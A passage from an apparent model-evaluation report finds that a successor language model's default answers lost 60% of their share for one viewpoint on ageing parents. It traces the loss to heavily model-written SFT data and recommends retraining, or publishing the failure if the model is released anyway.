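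Every average improved, and a single combined score would have been higher for the successor, even though the view about ageing parents, which 10% of people hold, lost 60% of its share. The average for the 12 views rose because the other 11 default scores increased by about 0.08 each.

The failure is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer collected 5,000 default answers from each model. The view appeared in 300 of the old model's answers and 120 of the successor's. If the answers are independent, the successor's share is between 32% and 49% of the old one, well below the 75% limit. A view that was equally common in both models would have passed about 95% of the time with this sample size. Another 5,000 answers to newly worded questions showed a similar fall.

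The steered score barely changed, so the successor can still argue for the view when someone asks. Both models started from the same base model. A checkpoint of the successor saved after SFT, before preference tuning, already gave the view in only 2.6% of its answers, so preference tuning explains little of the loss. A likely cause is the change in SFT data reported in the disclosure form. Model-written examples rose from 40% to 85% of the data, and a single teacher model wrote all the new ones.

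These results support delaying the release. The developer should put human-written family advice back into the SFT data, retrain the successor and repeat the whole benchmark, with new questions for the failed view. Repeating only the failed test could miss damage the repair does elsewhere.

The developer might decide that halving the rate of false reports is important enough to release the successor anyway. In that case, it should publish the failed result and keep the successor's family advice out of the next model's training data, so that the loss does not carry over.
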